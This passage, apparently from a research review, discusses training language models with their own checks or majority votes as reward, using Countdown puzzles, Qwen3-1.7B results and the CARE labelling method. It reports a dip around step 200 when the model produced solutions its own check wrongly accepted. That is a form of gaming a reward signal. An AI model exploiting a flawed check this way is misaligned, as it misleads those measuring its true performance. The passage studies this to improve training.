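Reward accuracy fell around step 200, when the model had begun to produce solutions that its own check wrongly accepted. It then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. He and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned to solve the puzzles rather than exploit the check. The recovery alone is weaker evidence than the rise in correct solutions, because even a check that accepted everything would become more accurate as more solutions became correct.

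The result depended on how well the model followed instructions. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B learned with only one of two checking prompts. The instruction-trained version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just above 60% to more than 80%.

Countdown is a favourable case because a short program can check every solution exactly. He and colleagues used such a program to measure the true reward. They argue that such programs remain reliable throughout training, whereas the model's own judgement changes, as the dip at step 200 illustrates.

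### Tasks without a reliable check

Formal proofs and puzzles with explicit rules can be checked exactly, as can computer code to the extent that its tests are thorough. For ordinary mathematics problems, a program can redo the arithmetic, but someone or something must first translate the question into code. If the translation contains the same misinterpretation as the rollouts, the program will confirm the wrong answer.

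Many other tasks have no such check. No program can recompute the best summary of a document or decide whether an explanation is clear. He et al. note that many general tasks also lack a good rule for deciding when two answers match, so even the vote is hard to apply. Liao et al. suggest document retrieval and simulators as future sources of evidence, but they tested only mathematics and logic puzzles.

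Where no check exists, people can still label a few questions. *TRUER* describes CARE, a method that chooses which questions to label by estimating how reliable each pseudo-label is and how much a correction would help. A true label can overturn a majority of any size. But if CARE estimated reliability from agreement alone, it would skip the questions on which the model is confidently wrong.
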